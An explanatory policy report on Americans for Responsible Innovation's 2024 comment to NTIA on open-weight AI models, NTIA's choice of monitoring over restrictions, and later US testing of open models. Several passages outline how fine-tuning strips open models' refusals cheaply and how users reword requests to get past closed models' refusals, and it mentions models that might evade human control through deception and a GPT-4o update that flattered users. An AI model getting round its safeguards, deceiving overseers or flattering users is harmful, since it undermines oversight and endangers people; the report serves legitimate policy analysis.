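# Americans for Responsible Innovation's 2024 comment to NTIA on open-weight AI models

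## What NTIA asked the public about open-weight models

In early 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, submitted a written comment on downloadable AI models to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In a July 2024 fact sheet, it recommended that the government monitor such models for emerging risks but not restrict those then available.

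ARI was responding to a public consultation on what happens when a developer makes an AI model's weights available to anyone.

### Weights, and why a release is permanent

A model's weights are the numbers that turn an input, such as a user's question, into an output. During training, an algorithm works through many examples and adjusts these numbers until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training, as NTIA explained in a February 2024 press release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) estimated that training Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, would cost about $6 million in rented computing.

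An open-weight model has weights that the public can download, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests to the model through a website or an API (an interface for other software) and receive only its answers.

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose, perhaps in a language the developer neglected. They can also compress it to run on cheaper machines or merge it with another model. They can run it on their own hardware, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send its records to an outside company. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the report it published in July 2024, describes these freedoms and their drawback, which is that the developer can no longer see what users do or stop them.

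She can also remove the safeguards. Developers often add filters that block harmful requests and answers, and they train the model itself to refuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that anyone with access to the model can easily switch off the filters, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. People have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

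Closed models differ from open ones in degree. Users also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, and some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs, which can weaken the models' refusals. But a closed provider can watch for abuse and cut off an account. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

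A release is permanent because people can copy the weights. If a developer deletes a model from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, everyone who has already downloaded it can still pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to keep any single party from controlling it. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, nobody can ensure that every existing copy of an open-weight model receives a safety update.

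The law may have some effect on large or heavily used models. NTIA observed that these are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that this affects how well takedown requests would work. Still, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the decision once the model is open.

### The order behind the consultation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. A later order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Section 4.6, on open weights, as printed in the Federal Register of 1 November 2023, opened by recognising "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the removal of safeguards as its example of a risk.

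Section 4.6 of Biden's executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult companies, academics, civil society and others about open-weight models and send the president a report with policy recommendations. The secretary was to act through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State. The consultation was to cover the risks that arise when people fine-tune the models or remove their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research, including AI safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage those risks and benefits. The section did not restrict any model or give the department new power to do so.

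It also reached only what the order defined as a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is one that developers can adapt to many tasks. The order's definition was narrower, and had five elements:

1. The developer trained the model on broad data.
2. The model generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns by predicting parts of its own training data, without labels from people.
3. It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights.
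4. It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

Three examples illustrated the fifth element. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It might also evade human control through deception or obfuscation, a risk that the glossary of NTIA's July 2024 report called "as-yet speculative".

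For open weights, the most important words are "could easily modify". A model that refuses to help with a weapon still meets the definition if brief fine-tuning would make it comply, and the order explicitly includes models with technical safeguards. The size requirement narrows the definition. Many capable open models were too small to count, as NTIA conceded in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, another chapter of its report. NTIA set the threshold at 10 billion parameters, a generous reading of "tens of billions", but warned that better training methods were letting smaller models match the capabilities of earlier, larger ones. If that trend continues, parameter count is a poor proxy for danger.

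### The request for comment

NTIA issued a request for comment on 21 February 2024. In such a notice, a federal agency puts questions to the public before it writes a report or a rule. The notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, appeared in the Federal Register on 26 February, with comments due by 27 March. Its nine numbered questions, most with several parts, fall into six groups.

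In its first group of questions, NTIA asked what "open" and "widely available" mean. For example, it asked whether a model is widely available once 10,000 organisations have its weights, once a million do, or only when the developer publishes them to everyone. NTIA also asked how long it takes for an open model to match a closed one. That lag is the time a government would have to prepare after a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model. The Center for AI Policy estimated the lag at about a year and a half and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year, while Meta replied that no general estimate was possible. Two years later, Casper and colleagues cited estimates of 6 to 12 months.

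NTIA asked about the risks of open-weight models to security, privacy and equity, about differences in access between countries, and about which risks were the most severe and which the most likely. It also asked about the benefits for competition, scientific research, safety and national security. In a separate question, it asked whether the risks or benefits would change if a developer released the training data or source code along with the weights.

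In its questions about safeguards, NTIA asked whether there are "ways to regain control over" weights that have already spread, what those methods would cost, and how reliable they are. It also asked which tests could reveal a model's risks before release, and how developers should store weights they mean to keep private.

The longest group of questions covered the government's options. NTIA asked what part the United States should play in setting risk metrics and standards, and in "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights". It asked whether sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub should host models that fall short of safety standards, and who should write those standards. It also asked about licences and the lessons of open-source software. Biden's order had separately required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and NTIA asked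 whether a computing-power threshold of that kind would remain a useful warning sign in the long run.

NTIA counted 332 written comments in a notice of 5 April 2024. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a scholar of data and AI governance at George Washington University, studied the consultation in *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025). She found that NTIA had asked about 52 questions and that most people answered only one or two. Many commented anonymously, most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome, and very few consumers took part. These findings are a good reason not to treat the comments as a poll of the public. Aaronson also claims that NTIA's final report included no details of the public's response, but this is an overstatement, because a footnote in the report's background chapter quotes seventeen commenters by name.

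### Marginal risk

The idea in that footnote was already in NTIA's request, which asked how the security risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and information resources. This comparison measures what is usually called marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing technology, such as web search, already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for assessing marginal risk in a paper dated 27 February 2024, the day after the request appeared in the Federal Register.

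As a made-up example, suppose 100 would-be fraudsters each want to write a convincing email from a bank in a language they speak badly. With only a search engine, 10 succeed by adapting old scam letters. With a closed model, 25 succeed. The model refuses blunt requests and the provider catches some fraudsters, but many get around the refusals by asking for an innocent-looking account notice. With an open model, 30 succeed, since they can remove the model's refusals and no provider is watching.

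Marginal risk is the open model's figure minus the baseline's. Compared with the search engine, the open model adds 30 − 10 = 20 frauds per hundred attempts. Compared with the closed model, it adds 30 − 25 = 5. One analyst calls its release a serious danger and another calls it a small addition because they disagree about what people would use if the open model did not exist, though both have the arithmetic right.

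The closed baseline also depends on the provider's safeguards, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are intrinsically safer. If the provider blocked fraud so well that its model gave no more help than a search engine, the second figure would rise from 5 to 20. Defences outside the model also reduce fraud. Email filters catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it, and if they stop nine messages in ten, the 20 extra frauds fall to 2.

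Their full method has six steps: name the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily new defences could meet it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also tried the method on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models as well. That judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, the images were far easier to produce than with Photoshop, and many of the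 models could run on a phone.

Most commenters welcomed the concept. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), written by scholars from Stanford and elsewhere, urged the agency to use it, and Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and several civil society groups made similar arguments. But the commenters agreed less than it appears, because they did not all choose the same baseline. The Center for Democracy & Technology, for example, wanted the comparison to include smaller models because, it said, their spread would be much harder to control.

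Under NTIA's own version, in the July report, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology (including search engines and smaller AI models), and from open models already in circulation. The last condition matters most for any decision to restrict a new release. If an older open model already lets 27 of the fraudsters succeed, the new one adds only 3. Seven successive releases that each add 3 would add 21 in total, though no single one would look alarming. NTIA did caution that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, but its three conditions do not account for the cumulative risk.

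Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so their results provide relatively little information about the next one. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. If the model is open, a restriction can no longer retrieve the copies by then.

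## ARI's comment and the position behind it

ARI's comment was one of the 332 that NTIA counted. Its text was unavailable at the time of writing, so the documents discussed below are evidence of ARI's general outlook, not of what it told NTIA. NTIA's full July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), quotes dozens of commenters in its endnotes, but not ARI. Most of the other commenters are missing from the endnotes too, so ARI's absence doesn't mean that officials ignored it.

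### Founders and funding

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and Eric Gastfriend, who had founded a health technology start-up, set up ARI in late 2023. Carson is its president and Gastfriend its executive director. They launched it publicly on 6 March 2024, three weeks before NTIA's deadline, so the comment on open weights was among its earliest public work.

In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) divided that work into three areas: current harms, such as algorithmic bias and election interference; national security, including export controls; and emerging risks, by which they meant threats that have only begun to appear and may develop unpredictably as AI improves.

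The founders did not mention open weights in the announcement. They came closest when they promised to work on "preventing the proliferation of dangerous capabilities" without stifling innovation. Capabilities can spread through published weights, but also through theft and the export of advanced chips, so the phrase is weak evidence that ARI wanted to restrict releases.

ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby more freely than a charity. At its launch, its founders wrote that individuals, not industry, funded it. ARI says on its web page *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities and operates independently of its donors. By March 2026 its named donors included three organisations (Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving) and individuals including Carson and Gastfriend.

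ARI's refusal of corporate money matters here because AI companies have commercial interests on both sides of the question. Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI sells access to closed ones, and both sent comments to NTIA. Aaronson found that kind of stake among most of the commenters who gave their names. ARI did not have one, though its donors may still have strong views on AI policy.

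### Ten principles that leave the question open

ARI names ten principles on its website but does not explain them there, so readers must infer how they apply to open weights. "Regulating according to risk" suggests that the government should restrict only models dangerous enough to justify it. But the principle does not specify what an open model should be compared with, and the size of the risk depends on that comparison.

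ARI also wants to counteract concentration, which is an argument for openness. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NTIA that open releases may spread power more widely across the AI industry because the developer no longer decides who can use the model. Rishi Bommasani and co-authors agreed that open models could increase competition among businesses that build on them, but thought they were unlikely to make the markets for computing and specialised hardware less concentrated.

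Another principle is to avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. A licensing scheme for open releases could protect sellers of closed models from competition from free models. A developer that profits from giving its models away has an incentive to lobby against any rules.

"Maintaining America's lead" is just as hard to apply. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models of similar performance. That is a reason to hold weights back. But RAND, a research organisation, advised NTIA to consider which foreign actors could re-create equally capable models. If a foreign developer can publish an equivalent, an American restriction would lose the benefits of release and prevent little of the harm.

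Two of the principles, "upskilling government" and "building regulatory muscle", are useful under any policy, because officials who cannot test a model have no good basis for deciding whether to restrict it. ARI also lists "navigating uncertainty" and "moving quickly", which are hard to do together when a release cannot be undone and the evidence may arrive late. Someone could accept all ten principles and still favour either free release or strict limits.

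### The March 2025 comment

A year after the NTIA consultation, the Trump administration asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) replied on 14 March with 26 recommendations on national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness. These show which dangers ARI took most seriously and which tools it preferred, but none was about whether developers should publish weights, so they don't reveal whether ARI's view on that had changed since 2024.

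ARI considered biology and cybersecurity the most plausible sources of catastrophe over the next four years. It expected frontier models to be able to design devastating cyberattacks or synthesise deadly pathogens within a few years, and it wanted to keep those abilities from terrorists and hostile states. It supported this forecast with an essay by Anthropic, a developer of closed models, and a January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that NTIA had also used.

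The British assessment is more guarded than ARI's forecast. In the passage NTIA quotes, the centre expected that finding and exploiting software flaws would still rely on human expertise in the near term, so any limited help from AI would go mostly to attackers who were already capable. It added that shortages of expertise, equipment, time and money might matter less as more sophisticated models spread.

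ARI's forecast is about what capable AI can do, whether its weights are open or closed. A conclusion about open weights also depends on how much harm the provider of a closed model could prevent. In an example OpenAI gave NTIA, it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a provider does lose the ability to monitor users and cut them off when they run a model themselves.

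#### Testing and safeguards

The recommendation from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) closest to open weights concerned the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a federal body that tests advanced models. ARI wanted AISI to track how the frontier of AI was changing the risks and to evaluate foreign models such as DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China. ARI proposed the foreign evaluations to assess America's strategic lead and inform decisions about how to maintain it, not to test whether a model was safe to release.

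ARI also wanted the government to require any laboratory that develops state-of-the-art models and receives federal contracts to demonstrate "robust safeguards" against the creation of biological and other weapons of mass destruction. ARI suggested the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, an evaluation by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, as one way to do this.

This requirement would be much harder for an open-weight developer to meet. The developer could train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training. NTIA cited work by Gade and colleagues in which doing so for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 cost less than $200 and left the model's performance intact. The developer might instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, but users can put it back. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, less than a month after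 the release of Evo, an open-weight model of DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

ARI did not say what it meant by "robust." If a safeguard must survive fine-tuning, ARI's rule could keep the developers of the most capable open models out of federal contracting. If the model only has to behave well as delivered, the rule would fail to address the main danger of open weights. Under either reading, a developer with no federal contracts could ignore the rule.

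#### Defences outside the model

Several of ARI's other proposals would work whether a model is open or closed. ARI supported rules requiring synthetic DNA companies to check their customers' identities and screen orders for harmful sequences. It explained that terrorists who obtained a pathogen's sequence after a model's safeguards failed would still need to make it. ARI also wanted the government to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before the next generation of AI attackers did.

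To help prevent crimes that depend on scale, such as scams and hacking, ARI asked for cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check riskier customers more strictly. It argued that existing identity checks were often aimed at foreign customers and large training runs, so foreign criminals could still rent American computing power through intermediaries to run models. Stricter checks could partly make up for the loss of control over an open model, because a cloud company can identify customers whom the model's developer never sees. But they would not affect people who own enough hardware. ARI also noted that designing a virus, unlike these crimes, does not depend on running thousands of copies of a model at once.

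Fake sexual images were the misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable. ARI backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which would make publishing such images without consent a crime, and the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. It also asked for federal research into detecting deepfakes, but did not propose limits on the image models themselves.

ARI wanted the government to act on security and other problems "before any of these issues turns into a crisis", in the words of Gastfriend, whom MacKenzie quotes in *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda*. Gastfriend warned that a hands-off approach would repeat the mistakes of social media policy.

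#### Keeping weights from adversaries

The 2025 comment is most in tension with open release where it discusses theft. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that foreign states would try to steal model weights that had cost billions of dollars to develop and might have decisive military, cyber or intelligence uses. It called the laboratories' defences "woefully inadequate" and asked US intelligence agencies to help by offering regular penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in. Laboratories leasing federal land would have to take part. Others could decline, but they would lose access to defence and other sensitive contracts.

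ARI took a similar position on exports. In a press release about a forthcoming AI export framework, it called for stopping the flow of AI technology to China and its military allies. It also reported that a House committee wanted the framework to limit access to advanced chips and model weights for countries that host Chinese military bases.

If a hostile state's possession of certain weights is a serious threat, publishing those weights creates the same threat, because the state no longer has to steal them. ARI's argument therefore implies that some models are too dangerous to release openly. It does not imply that any open model available in 2024 or 2025 was too dangerous, and ARI proposed no threshold for deciding which models are.

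## NTIA's findings and its choice of monitoring over restrictions

On 30 July 2024, NTIA advised the president to leave open weights unrestricted for now and to build up the government's ability to detect and respond to dangers. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it did not conclude that open models were safe. It also declined to judge whether open weights had marginal benefits that outweighed their marginal risks, either overall or in any single area such as cybersecurity.

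### Risks and benefits

NTIA's firmest finding was that open models had already raised the marginal risk of fake intimate images of real people, as Kapoor and colleagues had also concluded, and of child sexual abuse images. Abusers could produce enough of them to overwhelm police and online platforms' moderators.

But the models responsible were too small to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model that people have used to make such material, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of NTIA's 10-billion threshold. NTIA said no open text-to-image model exceeded the threshold in July 2024. A restriction that followed the order's definition would therefore not have covered the models behind the best-documented harm in the report.

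NTIA was less sure about political deception. In January 2024, someone used a closed voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in phone calls that discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, so keeping weights private does not prevent such fakes. Some researchers also said that the main difficulty in a disinformation campaign is distributing false content rather than producing it. If they are right, a model that produces more of it would help such a campaign little. On discrimination, NTIA saw both a risk and a benefit. Users can fine-tune away an open model's protections against biased answers, but outside researchers can also test the model for bias more thoroughly.

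NTIA expected open weights to help businesses that build products on existing models, but to do little about the dominance of the companies that train the largest ones. Meta alone planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, at a cost NTIA estimated to be $7 billion, while leading universities had hundreds. The National AI Research Resource, a proposed federal programme to give researchers computing power, would have cost $2.6 billion over six years. Free weights could therefore make the market look competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. NTIA also hoped that a wider choice of models would limit the damage from a flaw in any one of them, though a flaw in a single very popular open model could still cause widespread damage.

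The main geopolitical worry was that open weights would undercut US export controls on advanced chips. Those controls are meant to make it harder for certain countries to train powerful models. A government that downloads an American model doesn't need the chips to train its own, and can use the model for military work without the developer's knowledge. But NTIA argued that foreign companies might build on American models instead of a rival's, which would give the United States more influence over international norms. It also expected openness to strengthen ties with allies such as France and South Korea.

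NTIA could not say how much open models added to other countries' military research. It also noticed that the state-backed hackers in OpenAI's account had been using closed models, which weakened OpenAI's argument for closed models. Adversaries may therefore use closed models even when open ones are available.

On public safety, NTIA weighed the risks of weapons and cyberattacks against the benefits to defenders, such as a company being able to fine-tune an open model to detect intrusions. It thought that, in the near term, open weights might help attackers most with phishing and similar tricks. For more technical attacks, it repeated Kapoor and colleagues' point about existing tools and added that hackers might not bother to rework their methods around a new model.

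### The reasoning on biological weapons

NTIA began with two ways open weights could help someone make a biological weapon. First, they give access to advanced models to people who could not build one themselves or bypass a closed model's safeguards. Second, anyone who modifies an open model to help with weapons can share it, with instructions, without the developer finding out.

The danger depends partly on the kind of model. A chatbot mostly repeats existing information, so how much it adds to the danger depends on how hard that information is to find elsewhere. A biological design tool, which works with data such as DNA or protein sequences, can create new information. Few of these tools had reached 10 billion parameters, but NTIA wanted officials to consider any that were capable enough, whatever their size.

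NTIA then stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with these tasks than the internet did. In the surrounding passage, it relied on a RAND study in which testers played attackers. It mentioned one possible counterexample, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

This statement was stronger than the evidence allowed. In another note, NTIA quoted the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had pointed out that none of the small studies so far had tested models deliberately trained on relevant material, such as the virology literature, or a chatbot used together with a design tool. The center also knew of no published evaluation of how much design tools would help someone develop a weapon. The finding that chatbots gave little help therefore applied only to the models tested. NTIA conceded that earlier evaluations might not cover every available model.

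It next pointed out that an attacker who has the information must still obtain materials and produce the pathogen, which takes laboratory equipment and expertise. If that is the harder part, better information increases the danger less than it might seem to, and the government can reduce the risk by controlling materials instead of models.

NTIA expected future models to pose more risk if developers trained them on confidential or specially selected data, or greatly improved their multi-step reasoning. To learn how much of that risk would come from open weights, researchers would have to compare how hard it would be to trick a future closed model with how hard it would be to modify a future open one. NTIA considered the answer unclear and called for more research.

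Waiting for research is reasonable only if the government can still act when the results arrive. If the first model to give real help with a weapon has open weights, it may be too late to act. The Johns Hopkins center took a position close to NTIA's. It did not ask for export controls on open models in 2024, but it thought the biological risks were grave enough that the government should have such controls ready.

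### The three options

NTIA compared three policies: restricting the weights of dual-use foundation models, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restriction could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, or a licence that a developer must obtain before release. It could also mean staged release, in which the developer gives access to more people as it learns about the risks. Supporters argued that all these measures could keep dangerous biological models from people who would misuse them and deny other countries a shortcut in AI research.

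The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, favoured this option. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better methods for predicting when highly capable AI might arrive and sought to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA agreed that better forecasting was needed. How far the two disagreed about restrictions depends on when a model counts as high-risk. If its danger must first be demonstrated, CAIP's proposal is close to the last step of NTIA's procedure. Otherwise, CAIP would hold back some models that NTIA would let developers release.

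NTIA gave several reasons against restricting weights in 2024:

- Restrictions would slow research, including research on safety, and so reduce the supply of evidence about the risks themselves.
- Investment and talent might move to more permissive countries, and foreign developers could publish equivalent models anyway.
- A badly drawn rule could miss important harms, as the small image models showed.
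- Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

Researchers do not always need a public release, which weakens the argument about evidence. RAND and another commenter, Anthony Barrett, told NTIA that controlled access could provide many of the same benefits. But Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted that university laboratories develop most biological design tools, and that many academics lack the time, funding and infrastructure to offer controlled access through an API.

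The constitutional objection is also disputed. NTIA cited an article by Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. NTIA expected a restriction to face fewer legal challenges if it were based on something a model can do, such as evade human control, than if it were based on expression.

At the other extreme, the government could leave open models alone or promote them through subsidies and its own purchasing rules. Databricks, a cloud software company that publishes its own open model, told NTIA that developers should be allowed to release weights "even at the frontier level". It argued that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks and that a prohibition would create the biggest risks.

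NTIA accepted that this approach would burden developers least and might help academics regain ground they had lost to companies in AI research. But it would limit the government's ability to understand and prepare for new risks. If a developer released a model that created new biological or cyber threats, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

NTIA favored monitoring because it would preserve the benefits of openness while officials acquired the staff and knowledge to respond to particular risks. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would require significant public investment, and that reporting duties would burden small companies most and might expose trade secrets. It also acknowledged that if the government monitored badly, it could spend a great deal without reducing the risks much.

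Although NTIA chose monitoring, it kept restrictions as a possible response to what the monitoring might find. It also recommended that the government support open models in the meantime, for instance through subsidies.

### Collect, evaluate, act

The procedure in NTIA's *Recommendations* begins with collecting evidence, much of it from closed models. If the most capable models are closed and open ones later catch up, tests of closed models give advance warning of what open ones will be able to do. NTIA therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of leading closed models and, where it had the authority, to require them. It also wanted officials to decide which models needed testing before their developers released the weights, and to publish the results as far as possible.

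For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would keep a file listing one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. An indicator might be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how many people use a system.

The second step is to compare the indicators with their thresholds. NTIA also wanted officials to measure the lag between closed and open models, which it called the "policymaking runway". This lag gives officials time to respond before open models gain a capability, unless an open model reaches it first. Suppose the government needs nine months to test a closed model, agree on a response and bring it into force. If open models take 18 months to catch up, as the Center for AI Policy estimated, the response takes effect nine months before they do. If they take six months, the low end of Unlearn.AI's estimate,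 the weights are public three months before the response takes effect.

NTIA argued that officials should not rely on size to decide which models to watch. It pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several tests, though only the older model was large enough to meet the executive order's definition. NTIA listed nine other factors for officials to consider, including the training data, the computing power used and the number of people affected.

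In the third step, the government would consider intervening once a risk had crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. If the two were roughly equal, developers could keep releasing weights. The strongest measure would deny the public all access to a model, even through an API. A milder one would allow access only through a provider's servers. NTIA thought such measures should require significant evidence, and that in many cases the government could reduce risk more effectively in other ways, such as improving email filters or restricting dangerous materials. It suggested that existing export law or a new act of Congress might provide the legal authority, but did not examine this in detail.

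An appendix applies the procedure to the risk that AI could enable one person to build a weapon. The two indicators are how much training the person would need to succeed with the model's help and how easily they could get the materials. The table shows which responses NTIA listed for each combination. "Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models of certain classes. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on the use of sensitive data to fine-tune closed models.

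| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
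| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The grid includes restricting models as a possible response in 11 of its 16 cells. It is the only response in just two, where the law already controls the materials heavily. The grid does not help with the question Biden's order posed, because its "models" response covers open and closed models together, so an agency could not tell from it when to restrict open weights alone.

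NTIA offered the grid as an illustration, not as recommended thresholds, and left subject experts to set the actual thresholds. It gave no numerical threshold for any risk. It also did not name one agency to run the whole procedure, set a deadline for starting it, or estimate its cost.

NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks from foundation models or respond to them effectively, and a significant part of its advice was to build the capacity to do so. Until the government had that capacity, monitoring would in practice differ little from leaving open models alone.

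### How NTIA used the comments

Aaronson called the report "very thorough" but was much more critical of the consultation behind it. After removing duplicates, she counted 326 comments. Individuals sent 241, or 74 percent, and about a third of these individuals were anonymous. Firms sent 30, think tanks and university groups 25, non-profits 17, trade associations nine and others four. Most commenters supported open-source systems, though many of them also described risks.

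She then judged NTIA's conduct on a five-level scale from the International Association for Public Participation. The levels are informing the public, consulting it, involving it, collaborating with it and empowering it to decide. Aaronson concluded that NTIA had informed and consulted people but had done little at the three higher levels. She found only one piece of evidence that NTIA had considered the public's views, a speech by its head, Alan Davidson, six days before the deadline. Davidson said the agency had learned the importance of marginal risk and of treating openness as a matter of degree. Aaronson arranged to interview NTIA's staff in October 2024, but the agency cancelled.

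NTIA's 286 endnotes are better evidence of how it used the comments than the speech is. Some objections quoted in the endnotes, such as the one about free speech, also appear in the main text as reasons for or against a policy. But the notes cite only a handful of people who wrote in their own names and no anonymous commenters, although individuals sent three-quarters of the comments. Aaronson's complaint is therefore more convincing when applied to ordinary individuals than to organised groups.

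Even when NTIA cited an organisation, it did not always answer the group's main argument. For example, it cited the Center for AI Policy once, for its estimate of how far open models lagged behind closed ones, but did not mention the center's proposal to hold back high-risk weights.

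## Whether the government built the monitoring NTIA recommended

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if a risk crossed one. By the end of 2026, the government had put part of the first step in place. A federal testing body was publishing evaluations of leading open-weight models within weeks of their release. But no agency appears to have announced a threshold at which the government would reconsider open release, and federal action that year applied mainly to closed models and chips.

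### The institute and ARI's letters

The testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like NTIA, belongs to the Commerce Department. NIST writes voluntary standards and has no regulatory authority, so the institute could test a model but not stop its release. No statute established the institute, so a new administration could close it without Congress's approval.

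On 29 July 2024, the day before NTIA published its report, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, were the lead signatories of a letter asking the responsible committees in Congress to authorise the institute. The signatories argued mainly that many businesses were holding back from AI because they were unsure of the risks, and that voluntary guidelines would help those that lacked the expertise to write their own tests.

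The two groups also led a second letter, sent to the leaders of both chambers on 21 October, with more than 60 signatories. The signatories supported two bills that committees had already advanced, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, and asked for funding as well as legal authority. Meta and Hugging Face signed, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with opposing interests in open weights could all sign because the letter was a request for testing and standards and took no position on who may publish weights. Congress passed neither bill before its term ended in January 2025.

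ARI then turned to the Trump administration. MacKenzie's *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST* announced a letter from more than 20 technology entrepreneurs and executives asking the administration to support NIST, the institute and the National AI Research Resource. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testing body had survived, though without the statute ARI wanted. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to its survival.

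### What CAISI has tested

Between July and September 2026, CAISI published assessments of three Chinese open-weight models, each better at hacking than the one before.

The first was GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models CAISI compared it with. CAISI (2026) added that it had tested the safeguards only against cleverly worded prompts, and that there are other ways around them in an open model.

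The second assessment covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked on it together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. This is close to the pre-release testing NTIA wanted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

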